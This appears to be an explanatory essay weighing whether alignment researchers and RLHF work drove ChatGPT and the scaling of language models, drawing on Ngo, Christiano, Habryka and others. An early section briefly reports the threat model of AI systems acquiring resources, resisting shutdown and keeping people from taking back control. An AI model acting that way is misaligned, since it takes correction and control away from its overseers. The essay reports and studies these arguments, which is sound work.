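# Did alignment research and funding drive ChatGPT and the scaling of language models?

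## What went into ChatGPT, and what the question asks

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company, released to the public on 30 November 2022. Users typed a question or request into a web page, got an answer in fluent prose, and could ask follow-up questions. *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* (Thompson, 2022) reports that it had a million users within five days and 100 million within two months. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model that mainly programmers used, took up to two years to reach a million.

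Several of the methods and people behind ChatGPT came from a small research field whose members feared that very capable AI could be disastrous and wanted to make it safe. Its members have argued ever since about how much they are responsible for ChatGPT and the growth of language models that led up to it.

### The ingredients

A language model is a program that continues text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. It writes by choosing one, adding it to the passage and repeating the process. To train the model, developers run it over an enormous quantity of text and keep adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, so that its predictions improve. A model that has had only this training is called a base model. ChatGPT's base model came from a series that OpenAI called GPT-3.5. AIwire (2022)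 reported that the training material mixed text and computer code from before the last quarter of 2021. A base model contains a great deal of information about the world, but it makes a poor assistant. If a user types in a question, it may reply with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest remedy. People write examples of good answers, and the developers train the base model further to imitate these examples. According to OpenAI's launch post (2022), human trainers wrote conversations for ChatGPT in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these dialogues with the examples it had used for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions.

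The ingredient people argue about most is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. The score is easy to define for a game, but nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer, so RLHF gets the score from people. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks the method into three steps. Developers collect human judgements of a model's outputs, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly. The method is attractive because most people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one.

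For ChatGPT, trainers ranked several answers to the same message, and OpenAI repeated the whole process several times. At launch, OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because trainers tended to prefer longer answers that looked thorough.

The last ingredient, unrelated to machine learning, was a web page with a text box, free to use during what OpenAI called a research preview. Until then, most users of OpenAI's models had reached them through an interface for software developers. VentureBeat's launch coverage, *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, reports that OpenAI released another model of the same series, davinci-003, at about the same time. Like ChatGPT, davinci-003 had gone through RLHF, whereas its predecessor, davinci-002, had only had supervised fine-tuning. Few people outside the industry remember davinci-003, which is some reason to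 think the web page mattered a good deal, but the comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT was also trained on dialogue.

The base model was a product of scaling, the practice of improving a model by using more parameters, data and computation. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, far more than OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI researchers had published formulas, known as scaling laws, that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and computation. These formulas gave companies a reason to expect that a bigger model would be worth its cost.

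It is hard to tell what each ingredient contributed, even in a single case. OpenAI's launch post compares InstructGPT's and ChatGPT's answers to a request to describe Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT accepted the premise and wrote that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT answered that he died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit anyway. ChatGPT's answer is clearly better. But both models had been trained with RLHF, and ChatGPT also had a newer base model, training on dialogue and further rounds of feedback. We can't tell from one pair of answers which of these made the difference.

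### The worry and the plan

Alignment research is work meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Paul Christiano, one of the main figures in this history, told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview that an aligned system is "trying to do what you want it to do". This definition doesn't cover how good the system is at doing it. A system's capabilities are what it can do, for whatever purpose, and a very capable system could be badly misaligned.

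People worried about that combination well before any AI system could hold a conversation. The early discussion was largely outside university computer science and centered on the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute he co-founded, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. They argued, roughly, that nothing rules out machines that think better than people, and that a machine good enough at AI research could help build its own successors, so the change might come fast. They also argued that training might leave a system with goals other than those its designers intended, and that nearly any goal gives a system reason to acquire resources and stop people from switching it off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had developed this last point in a paper on the drives such systems would share.

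In the interview with Filan, Christiano described a less dramatic scenario that is perhaps easier to take seriously. He imagined machines doing almost all of the important mental work, as if there were ten bad employees for every human being. People might then have nobody else to give the work to, and the machines might be able to stop them from taking it back. He guessed that humanity would lose 10 or 20 per cent of its potential to alignment failures, averaged over good and bad outcomes.

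Most machine learning researchers at the time thought this concern was far-fetched. Andrew Ng, a prominent researcher, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the concern to a wider audience, with an endorsement from Bill Gates on its cover.

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, looks back on the alignment field in a series of essays. *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (Ngo, 2026) describes the field's plan for researchers worried about AI as "differentially advancing alignment over capabilities". This meant that knowledge of how to control AI systems should grow faster than the systems' power, so that it would be ready by the time it was needed. The plan did not require anyone to stop developing AI, but it implied that researchers should be cautious about speeding it up.

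The essay *A note about differential technological development*, whose title is an older and broader name for the same idea, gives a reason for the caution. Some research is serial, meaning that each step depends on the one before, so adding researchers doesn't help much. The essay compares this to general relativity, which took one person years of rethinking. If alignment research is like that, adding people near the end can't make up for years lost to faster progress in AI. An imagined opponent in the essay replies that people will take the problem far more seriously once it is close, and that there will be far more money for solving it. If the opponent is right, speeding up AI by a year does much less harm. Much of the later dispute comes from this disagreement.

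The word "plan" makes the field sound better organised than it was. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, Ngo (2026) doubts that the idea did much to guide MIRI's own research. He says it became important later, when people from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the uses of money and effort that do the most good, joined the field and began to justify research by its expected consequences.

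The plan also had a difficulty from the start, because a method that gets a model to do what people ask will usually make the model more useful to customers as well. Casper and colleagues describe RLHF as both a technique for studying alignment and a practical tool for preparing commercial systems, and they call for closer study of how the two are related.

### Laboratories, a funder and five researchers

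Three companies recur in this history. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others launched OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and in 2021 founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, paid for much alignment research and made a large grant to OpenAI in 2017.

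The researchers moved between these places, which is one reason the credit is hard to divide. Christiano joined OpenAI full time in 2017 after a doctorate in learning theory, worked on RLHF there, and later ran its language model alignment team. His manager was Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety work and then the push to larger models. Geoffrey Irving arrived in mid-2017 and started the team that applied human feedback to language models. He later moved to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model. Jan Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and took over Christiano's team in 2021. John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI from the beginning, worked mainly on reinforcement learning and pioneered the algorithm that OpenAI later used to train ChatGPT against its reward models.

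These details come mostly from Ngo's second essay and Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Both men describe events in which they or their colleagues took part. They disagree about how to interpret those events, but much less about who worked where.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Yudkowsky introduces DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
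| 2015 | OpenAI launches, and Open Philanthropy makes its first grant for AI safety |
| 2016 | Amodei, Christiano, Schulman and others publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |
| 2017 | Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind publish the version of RLHF that became standard |
| 2018 | Irving starts a larger team at OpenAI to fine-tune language models |
| 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2, and Irving's team completes its first RLHF project on language models |
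| May 2020 | OpenAI presents GPT-3 |
| 2020 | Irving and Jack Rae begin Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model |
| Start of 2021 | Christiano leaves OpenAI |
| 2021 | Amodei and colleagues found Anthropic |
| January 2022 | OpenAI releases InstructGPT |
| Early 2022 | OpenAI finishes training ChatGPT's base model |
| 2022 | Anthropic and DeepMind each publish work on a chat assistant trained with RLHF |
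| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI opens ChatGPT to the public |
| Early 2023 | ChatGPT passes 100 million users |

### Four questions in one

To ask whether alignment research "drove" ChatGPT is to ask several things together, and people who seem to disagree are often answering different ones.

One question is who did the work. Papers, credits and recollections can settle much of this, but the answer depends on how far back one looks. The acknowledgements in OpenAI's launch post begin with Schulman and include Leike, but not Christiano, Irving or Amodei, who had all left the company. Those three of the five researchers are therefore excluded if only the people who built the product count, but included if the count extends to people who developed its training method or pushed for larger models.

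Another question is why they did it. Work is alignment-motivated, whatever its effect, if the person who did or funded it said at the time that the main purpose was to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Motive can be hard to establish. Ngo remembers Schulman explaining, around 2021, that WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, counted as an alignment project because a model able to look things up would be more honest. According to Ngo, WebGPT was ChatGPT's direct predecessor, and this explanation helped attract researchers who cared about alignment. But honesty may not have been the main reason for building WebGPT.

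The counterfactual impact of a person, a group or a grant is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. It can be close to zero even when there is no doubt about who did the work. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both had papers for a telephone filed at the United States patent office on 14 February 1876. Bell certainly invented his telephone, but without him the world would very probably have had telephones at about the same time. Similarly, Christiano and his colleagues plainly developed the form of RLHF that went into ChatGPT, but without them another laboratory might still have developed it by 2022 or soon afterwards.

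The researchers' counterfactual impact on ChatGPT would be smaller if somebody else would have developed RLHF without them, or if supervised fine-tuning would have made a chatbot nearly as good without RLHF. These possibilities need different evidence: what rival laboratories were doing is relevant to the first, and comparisons between training methods are relevant to the second.

The last question is whether the result was good. People who expect great benefits from AI and little danger will welcome any speedup, while people who expect catastrophe unless alignment catches up will regret it. Whether anyone deserves blame is a separate question. Ngo says he is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, but he argues that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals should not have great power. That criticism could hold even if events turn out well.

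There are three positions on this question. Ngo holds that alignment researchers were a major force behind both ChatGPT and the scaling of language models, and so worked against their own plan. Christiano holds that early RLHF research was worth doing and sped AI up very little, because simpler training would have worked nearly as well and others would have taken up RLHF anyway. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which works on methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided, argues in a reply to Ngo's essay that alignment work was bound to make AI more commercial and so speed up its development, but that the good it has done may well justify the speedup.

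## The view that alignment researchers were a main driver

Richard Ngo published the fullest case for this view in August 2026, in the second essay of his series *What just happened?*. He joined DeepMind in 2018 and worked on its safety team, left in 2020 for research at Cambridge, and went to OpenAI in 2021. According to Hsu's *Dreamers and Doomers*, he worked on OpenAI's governance team, forecasting the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, before he resigned. OpenAI had presented GPT-3 the year before he arrived, so he relies on what colleagues told him and on two books by journalists for the decisions that led to it. He often qualifies these passages with "my understanding is".

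### The same steps at three companies

Ngo's main observation is that at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, people who said they were working on alignment helped to build large language models and then applied RLHF to them. He concludes that alignment researchers were partly responsible for all three ChatGPT-like systems of 2022, namely ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Anthropic's forerunner of Claude.

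Around 2018, Christiano and Irving at OpenAI and Leike, then still at DeepMind, each had a proposal for scalable oversight. Christiano's proposal, iterated amplification, assumed that if a system that imitates a person is safe, people could combine many such systems into a more capable one that is still safe. Ngo thinks the engineering that followed had little to do with these proposals. The researchers applied RLHF to simple behaviours in toy environments and then to language models, and he thinks this differed little from what "a prescient capabilities-maximizer would have been doing". For example, Christiano's theory relied heavily on imitation being safe, but the researchers added reinforcement learning because it performed better. They had justified RLHF as a first step towards scalable oversight, but Ngo says the next step has more or less never come. Over the same years, Amodei pushed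 OpenAI towards larger models, partly on the grounds that alignment research needed them.

DeepMind came to language models late. Its most senior scientists had firm views about which algorithms would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any mental work a person can, and Ngo recalls that the company paid little attention to GPT-1 or even GPT-2. The few people there who took AGI seriously mostly thought it would need a body. One team worked on a virtual world called Gaia, where they hoped that agents hunting and eating each other would repeat some of the evolution of intelligence. Ngo doesn't think anything came of it. In his account, Irving's arrival from OpenAI started the first real push for language models, and Irving went on to lead the work on Sparrow. DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis later said he had expected the method to fail because it seemed too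 easy, and added, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." This supports Ngo's account, especially since Hassabis did not invent the method and had doubted it. But it is a recollection about one model, and Hassabis was not comparing RLHF with other kinds of training.

Anthropic's first paper, *A general language assistant as a laboratory for alignment*, described training an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless as a way to tackle alignment directly. Ngo objects that Anthropic had no existing assistant to correct and was inventing one to have something to align. He also objects that if "helpful" is part of alignment, work that makes a product more useful counts as alignment research. But he credits Anthropic with holding Claude back until after ChatGPT's release.

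A commenter on the essay cited measurements of this blurring from *Safetywashing*, a paper that compared models' scores on safety tests with their general capabilities. On about half the tests, including tests of alignment with human preferences, the two were highly correlated. That fits Ngo's claim that the line between alignment and capabilities has lost most of its meaning, but it doesn't show who made the models more capable.

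After publishing his essay, Ngo retracted his claim that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even the paper on scaling laws, which did a great deal to persuade academics that AGI was plausible. Commenters had replied that OpenAI kept the paper back for about six months, and one said they had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo had inferred Amodei's attitude from his position as team leader and senior author, and he still found it odd that a paper could come out against the team leader's wishes. The correction also weakens an earlier passage, still in the essay, that treats the paper's release as some evidence that Amodei had no coherent plan.

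### The reasoning Ngo blames

Ngo calls what went wrong "pragmatic alignment", meaning that a whole group of people justified their work by its expected consequences for AGI and almost never challenged anyone who misused such arguments. The future could go many ways, so a person under pressure can nearly always find one in which the work they already want to do helps.

Ngo gives a deliberately simplified history. Before joining OpenAI, Christiano worked directly on the hard parts of alignment. At OpenAI he worked on RLHF, which he expected to prepare the way for that research. Amodei then scaled up the models, which he said would help work like Christiano's. Ngo says people came to see Amodei as a typical example of someone who cares about alignment, and this reputation helped him build Anthropic.

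Ngo attacks at length an argument about overhangs. An overhang is unused potential, such as idle computing power, that could allow a sudden jump in capabilities once someone exploits it. Some alignment researchers argued that it was safer to use up this potential early so that later progress would be slower. Ngo thinks people applied the argument to whichever input they wanted to speed up (algorithms, investment, public understanding of what models could do) and assumed that something else would hold progress back. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the limiting factor is always taken to be whatever nobody in AI safety has yet decided to work on. The supply of hardware was the most plausible candidate, but AI has drawn in so much money that it accounted for 39 per cent of real growth in the United States economy in the first nine months of 2025, and some of that money buys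 more hardware.

A commenter replied that Ngo had misread the argument, since its supporters had always agreed that early work brings powerful AI sooner. Their point was that if AI reaches a dangerous level sooner, there will be fewer chips to run it on, so it will pass through that level more slowly and people will have more time to react. This is a better argument than the one Ngo attacks, and his point that early progress compounds does not refute it. His point about money is a stronger objection, and the commenter granted that the argument could fail if impressive models lead investors to pay for more hardware.

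Ngo also heard colleagues at DeepMind argue that language models were a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning. If they believed this, he says, they should have been reluctant to pioneer RLHF, which brings reinforcement learning back in. He takes this contradiction as significant evidence of insincerity. This inference is weak, because he doesn't remember who first made the argument, and the people who made it may not be the people who developed RLHF. Someone could also reasonably think that adding a little reinforcement learning to a language model is less dangerous than training an agent entirely by reinforcement learning.

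He believes the habit continues. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a response to his first essay, quotes his list of current strategies that he expects to repeat old mistakes. The list includes building automated alignment researchers, which he considers very close to building automated capabilities researchers, and trusting Anthropic as the field once trusted OpenAI.

### Habryka and the obstacle to selling language models

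Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the online forum where much of this dispute takes place, made a narrower argument in an exchange with Christiano in early 2023. He said that companies had struggled to sell language models because the models were hard to control, and that RLHF removed much of that difficulty. He thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that they said controversial things. Developers could in principle have written enough example conversations to prevent this, but he thought that would have been much more work and given them less control. Christiano replied that the earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were far weaker.

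Habryka said he had been making this argument for two years before ChatGPT came out. He remembered people usually replying that if RLHF made language models easier to sell, people who cared mainly about capabilities would already be working on it, and since they weren't, it probably didn't. He also remembered the same people saying that their own work on RLHF mattered because it might well not happen otherwise. Anyone who said that would find it awkward to argue later that others would have done the work anyway. Habryka admitted that his memory of the conversations might be faulty, and Christiano answered that he had always thought someone else would probably take up RLHF.

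The reply Habryka remembered looks weak after ChatGPT. Companies can overlook a profitable method for years, particularly when it needs a combination of skills that few of them have. Habryka pointed out that, apart from Anthropic, no capabilities-focused laboratory had set up its own RLHF system in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He left Anthropic out because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The gap was actually two and a half years, which helps his case. He did not mention Sparrow, which DeepMind had described before ChatGPT's release, but Ngo's account of Irving's move from OpenAI partly explains why Sparrow is not independent evidence either. The absence of competitors was therefore a bad reason to think RLHF worthless. Judging how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success requires other comparisons, such as InstructGPT with GPT-3 or ChatGPT with Microsoft's Bing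 chatbot.

Habryka was also worried about the race he thought ChatGPT had set off between Google and Microsoft. He considered both companies much less careful than the existing AGI laboratories, and he thought regulation would be harder with both of them committed to AI.

### Accounts from outside the field

The journalists Karen Hao and Sebastian Mallaby have reached conclusions similar to Ngo's, Hao in *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, and Mallaby in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a book about Hassabis and DeepMind. Ngo quotes both in *What just happened?* but thinks they are only partly right.

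Hao reports Amodei explaining that nobody knew what AGI would look like, so OpenAI looked for systems that presented some of the same opportunities and difficulties, hoping that handling those would prepare it for AGI. She observes that this makes sense only if AGI is coming whatever OpenAI does, an assumption she rejects. She thinks the race to build enormous models could not have started anywhere else, because it needed OpenAI's billionaire backers, its unusual ideology and Altman's talent for raising money. Ngo says she doesn't take Moore's law seriously enough, because computing power was getting steadily cheaper and somebody else would eventually have been able to build large language models. This seems right, but it also limits his own case. If cheap computing would have brought large language models anyway, alignment researchers could have changed when they arrived and who built them,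 but probably not whether they arrived.

Mallaby calls the scaling up of GPT-2, which he says Amodei, Irving and Christiano favoured, "the starting gun in a destabilizing AI race". Christiano has told Ngo that he did not support it. Mallaby also describes Irving warning his new colleagues at DeepMind that they were already in a race without knowing it. Ngo finds it notable that two outsiders both identified safety arguments that had backfired. Their agreement gives his view some support, but less than two fully independent investigations would, because both writers rely partly on the recollections of the people involved.

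Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres blame the ideology rather than the technique. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they group together transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, whose initials spell TESCREAL. They trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that they inspired the attempt to build AGI. On this account, people who expect AGI to bring utopia and people who fear it will cause extinction belong to the same tradition. Gebru and Torres would rather engineers built systems that have a limited, well-defined purpose and that others can test.

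Their criticism concerns why anyone wanted AGI, so it would stand even if RLHF had added nothing to ChatGPT, and it can't be used to judge how much any particular researcher contributed. One commenter on Ngo's essay made a milder version of the point. The commenter wrote that LessWrong grew out of transhumanism and that many people in AI safety are at heart more excited by AI than repelled by it, so they welcome new capabilities and are careless about advancing the next one. The commenter thought researchers in AI ethics tend to dislike the technology, and had not seen them advance it by accident.

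### Early warnings

Some people objected long before ChatGPT. In December 2015, the month OpenAI launched, the blogger Scott Alexander criticised its promise to share its work with everyone. He feared that openness would let careless developers run a powerful system before careful ones had learned to control it. Ben Hoffman's post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) told the story of people who worried about AI, gave money to those they trusted to solve the problem, and so made it worse. The alignment researcher Adam Shimi later wrote another post that Ngo counts among the few early discussions of the field's reluctance to criticise AGI companies. When Ngo reread it for his essay, he found that he had strongly downvoted it at the time, which he thinks he did because he feared the field would alienate OpenAI.

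People inside the companies had further reasons to keep quiet. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff commented on the essay that, from 2018, the company guided researchers to dismiss existential risk as science-fiction alarmism when asked about it. The commenter said that changing this took months of internal campaigning, and that the resistance came from middle management, not from the top.

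These warnings show that people could foresee harm from founding and supporting an AGI company. They are weaker evidence that anyone could foresee harm from RLHF, since Alexander was writing about openness and Hoffman about OpenAI's existence and funding. Only Habryka's earlier arguments were about RLHF itself, and we know of them mainly from his own recollection. On the other side, a commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky, one of the field's best-known pessimists, had praised an OpenAI paper that used RLHF to train models to summarise text. He liked that the researchers had realised their method would break down if they pushed it too hard, and had measured how much. Ngo was surprised, and said this moved him a bit from thinking that RLHF had gone wrong predictably towards thinking it was a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

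### Whether Ngo has to measure the harm

Several readers objected that Ngo accuses people of reasoning badly without showing how much harm they did. The researchers he criticises mostly agree that speeding up AI is bad, other things being equal, but they think the benefits of their work outweigh the harm. One commenter argued that Ngo would have to compare those benefits and harms to show that the researchers were wrong by their own standards. Another reader, responding to Ngo's first essay, *What just happened?*, suggested a less damning explanation, which is that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, so it isn't clear that any feasible strategy would have produced a much better ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress.

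Ngo's word for the failure, "pessimization", which means bringing about the opposite of one's stated goals, raises a related problem. A commenter said that the natural test is whether the field made things worse than doing nothing would have, not whether it did worse than it could have by working only on alignment. By that second, looser test, one could accuse effective altruists of pessimizing animal welfare merely because some of them work on other causes. Ngo uses the word even more loosely. He compares it to "optimizing" and says that it refers to pressure in a direction, without implying that the worst outcome has happened.

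Ngo replies that he doesn't feel able to show that the costs outweighed the benefits, and doesn't believe his opponents can show the reverse. Both calculations depend on guesses about what would have happened otherwise, and people who want to do the work have a strong incentive to guess in their own favour. He compares them to an investor who agrees that the market is in a bubble but promises to sell just before it bursts. He therefore relies on evidence about how people argued. For example, the original version of Christiano's retrospective on RLHF did not mention ChatGPT, which Ngo considers far below Christiano's usual standards. He wants the field to treat appeals to such guesses as rationalization unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity, for instance by being willing to criticise an employer.

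The commenter who had asked for the comparison agreed that such evidence could count, but was not convinced that Christiano's retrospective was an example of it. They also thought a norm as strict as Ngo's would rule out too many good strategies. They preferred a community in which people earnestly try to estimate consequences, even if they sometimes fool themselves.

Ngo can defend his conclusion about trust in this way, since we may reasonably distrust someone whose arguments always favour what they already wanted to do. But the defence doesn't support the historical claim he made in the same discussion, that people who think clearly enough to take alignment seriously produce orders of magnitude more capabilities progress than equally clever researchers who don't. He offers no measurement of that effect, and knowing whether a researcher rationalized a project or reasoned carefully about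 it isn't enough to know how much the project changed the industry.

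## The view that their contribution was small or replaceable

Paul Christiano published his retrospective on RLHF in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. He mostly argues that researchers needed RLHF as a first step towards harder alignment problems. In a short passage on whether the method sped up AI, he says that RLHF did not yet matter much to AI companies' earnings, and that other people would have had more reason to develop it as it became more important to those earnings. He defended this view at greater length in the comments, mainly against Habryka.

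Christiano started from the general expectation that safety researchers' accidental contribution to capabilities would usually be a small part of total progress. They were a small fraction of the people working on AI, they were not trying to speed it up, and each additional person adds less to a crowded field. One commenter objected that capabilities are much easier to advance than alignment, so even a few researchers could advance them a lot by accident. Christiano answered that if capabilities are easy to advance, they are easy for everyone, so the alignment researchers' share of the total stays the same.

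This is a reasonable starting point, but it is an average over many projects. Christiano acknowledged that the details of a particular case could override it, and a method used in ChatGPT, the fastest-growing consumer product at the time, is an obvious candidate for such an exception.

### Imitating good conversations

Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had used only supervised fine-tuning on good dialogues. He had seen direct comparisons of davinci-002 with davinci-003, its successor trained with RLHF, and said the difference was real but modest. He also expected that developers could fix many of a model's obvious faults with cruder techniques.

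Habryka had pointed to the labour of writing example conversations. Christiano replied that OpenAI had surely written some anyway, and that such examples specify a model's behaviour more finely than rankings do. He thought the problem with supervised fine-tuning was just that it gave worse results. But OpenAI already had the example conversations and still went to the expense of RLHF, so its staff presumably thought the improvement was worth having.

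Another commenter suggested that the two methods might usually produce equally good answers but differ in how often they produce terrible ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot to the public worries mostly about the terrible answers. If the commenter is right, Christiano's comparisons could be accurate and still miss what mattered commercially, because ordinary test questions show little about how a model behaves when thousands of people try to provoke it. In *What just happened?*, Ngo also rejects the claim about imitation, citing OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT and the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

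### Whether Schulman would have done it anyway

Christiano also thought somebody else would probably have developed RLHF for language models. He believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and he thought that without him Schulman "would pretty obviously do this or something else equally good". Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had similar research tastes to Christiano's. He had moved to language models because GPT-3 did so well compared with other kinds of model, not because of RLHF. Christiano had also talked to many people at OpenAI before starting on RLHF, and afterwards he was sure that somebody would try reinforcement learning on language models.

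Habryka thought Schulman was a poor example because Schulman was partly motivated by safety. He guessed that Schulman would have dropped the work if someone had argued forcefully that it removed an obstacle to selling language models. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Both men were relying on their impressions of him. Schulman's record fits either guess, since it includes both *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and years of ordinary reinforcement learning.

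Habryka's objection shows that replacing Christiano with Schulman would not remove alignment researchers from the history, though it doesn't show that Christiano was irreplaceable. In *What just happened?*, Ngo extends this point to the whole industry. He says that if OpenAI hadn't built a chatbot like ChatGPT, the people most likely to build one were also researchers who described their work as alignment and told themselves that someone else would do it. Each of them could have been right that their own effect was small, even if the group's effect was large. To rule out a large group effect, Christiano would need the kind of example Habryka asked for, an RLHF team at a company that he and his colleagues hadn't influenced.

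Christiano's claims about imitation and about Schulman are connected. He said that if people had never adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well. Without the early research, the world would have lost roughly the advantage of RLHF over the next best method, multiplied by the time until somebody else developed it. A big advantage gives companies a strong reason to look for a better method, which shortens that time. The delay might be long if the advantage is small, but then little is lost. The total loss is large only if RLHF was much better than the alternatives and competitors still failed to adopt it.

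Habryka thinks that is what happened. The multiplication can also mislead if there is a threshold. A chatbot that is slightly too offensive to release brings in no money, so even a modest improvement from RLHF could have decided whether there was a product.

### Doing it sooner

One commenter argued to Christiano that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work made no difference, good or bad, and that if they wouldn't have, he was responsible for a harmful advance in capabilities. Christiano rejected the first claim. He said that doing things sooner or in a different way matters a lot, and is the main effect anyone has in most of science and engineering.

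This is surely right, and it limits what he can conclude from the claim about Schulman. If someone else would have followed, Christiano's effect was smaller but not zero, and its size depends on how long the delay would have been. The same reasoning applies to both benefits and harms. If early RLHF gave alignment research a useful head start, it may have given companies one too. A commenter on *What just happened?* complained of "a kind of accounting fraud" in arguments for speeding AI up, in which people take credit for the good effects of their work but assume the bad ones would have happened anyway.

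Christiano answers this charge by saying that his team worked on RLHF before it was a big deal commercially, and that others would have developed it later, when it mattered. Researchers could use the method to study alignment from 2017, while companies had little use for it until their models were good enough to sell. If companies would have developed it themselves by then, as he thinks, the benefits and harms of his team's work could differ in size. But this argument works only if others would have had the method ready by about 2022, when it began to matter commercially.

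The argument against his work that he found most compelling was that the research meant to follow RLHF mostly didn't work at GPT-3's scale and seemed to start working only later. He had expected methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, to give interesting results with Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models. He was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that work with small models. If so, the head start was worth less to alignment than he had hoped.

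### The chat page and the surprise

Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded because the public had badly underestimated language models. People had not noticed the progress since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was. Then OpenAI released a model that talked directly to its users and was easy to access, and it went viral. He expected people to recognize what language models could do sooner or later, probably when GPT-4 was released if not before. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so on this view ChatGPT brought the surprise forward by less than four months. He thought one could reasonably call releasing ChatGPT a very destructive decision by OpenAI, but that this criticism would have little to do with RLHF.

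Others in the same debate gave more weight to ChatGPT's interface. OpenAI already sold access to instruction-following models through its programming interface (API), and anyone with an account could try them in the Playground, a web page meant mainly for developers. One commenter pointed out that a GPT-3.5 model of this kind had been available there without causing nearly as much excitement. The commenter concluded that ChatGPT took off because ordinary users found it more intuitive, and that a company with a powerful base model could have made a chatbot without RLHF. Another guessed that a journalist or investor would have been about as impressed by a model that relied on imitation and clever prompts.

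Some users remembered it differently. One had tested davinci-002 by having it write dialogues and running a few small Turing tests, with unimpressive results. The same user tried ChatGPT on the day it came out and quickly felt it was much better at conversation, but admitted they might have prompted the older model badly. Another user, who had been experimenting with GPT-3 the month before, found the two interfaces about equally convenient. This user thought the big change was that ChatGPT kept track of a long conversation, and doubted that RLHF was the cause. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that the model had improved as well as the interface, possibly for reasons unrelated to human feedback.

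The chat page can't have been enough by itself. Earlier chatbots had also been easy to talk to, but they ran on much weaker models. Success seems to have needed both a good model and an easy way to use it. The disappointing reception of the API models shows that a fairly good model was not enough, but not whether a good page with a worse-behaved model would have done as well.

The chat format also came partly from WebGPT, the browsing model that had attracted alignment researchers. A researcher who was around the team at the time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and the RLHF training. But a question-and-answer format is an obvious idea, so this connection probably adds little to the alignment researchers' share of the credit.

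Christiano's prediction about GPT-4 has a similar weakness. By his own account, the public had failed to appreciate GPT-3 for two and a half years. If the reason was that only developers used it, a better model sold in the same way might also have gone unnoticed for some time. The public would have quickly appreciated what GPT-4 could do only if OpenAI or someone else had also made it easy for ordinary people to use.

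### Fundamentals and single decisions

These arguments reflect a more general disagreement about how technology develops. Christiano said that he tends to give more weight to fundamentals, such as the state of the science and the money to be made, which push many people in the same direction at once. He said that Habryka tends to see events as contingent and random, and that he found Habryka's explanations implausible for other technologies as well.

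He thought Habryka was crediting ChatGPT with so large an effect on AI investment that crediting other causes as generously would account for far more investment than there actually was. The other causes he listed included the existence of OpenAI, Microsoft's willingness to invest in it, the surprising effectiveness of the transformer (the neural network design that GPT models use), and Google's early decision not to scale up language models aggressively. Habryka replied that ChatGPT was by far the most successful AI product to date, and that in fields where a few successes dwarf the rest, the biggest one can easily deserve a large share of the credit.

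Christiano then corrected his own argument in Habryka's favour. Suppose that investment in a given year could typically have come out 100 units higher or lower than it did, and that 100 independent causes contribute equally to this uncertainty. Each cause can then be worth 10 units, not just one, because some causes push investment up while others push it down, so they partly cancel. Their variances, the squares of their typical deviations, add up. A hundred causes of 10 units each give a total variance of 100 × 10², or 10,000, which is the square of 100.

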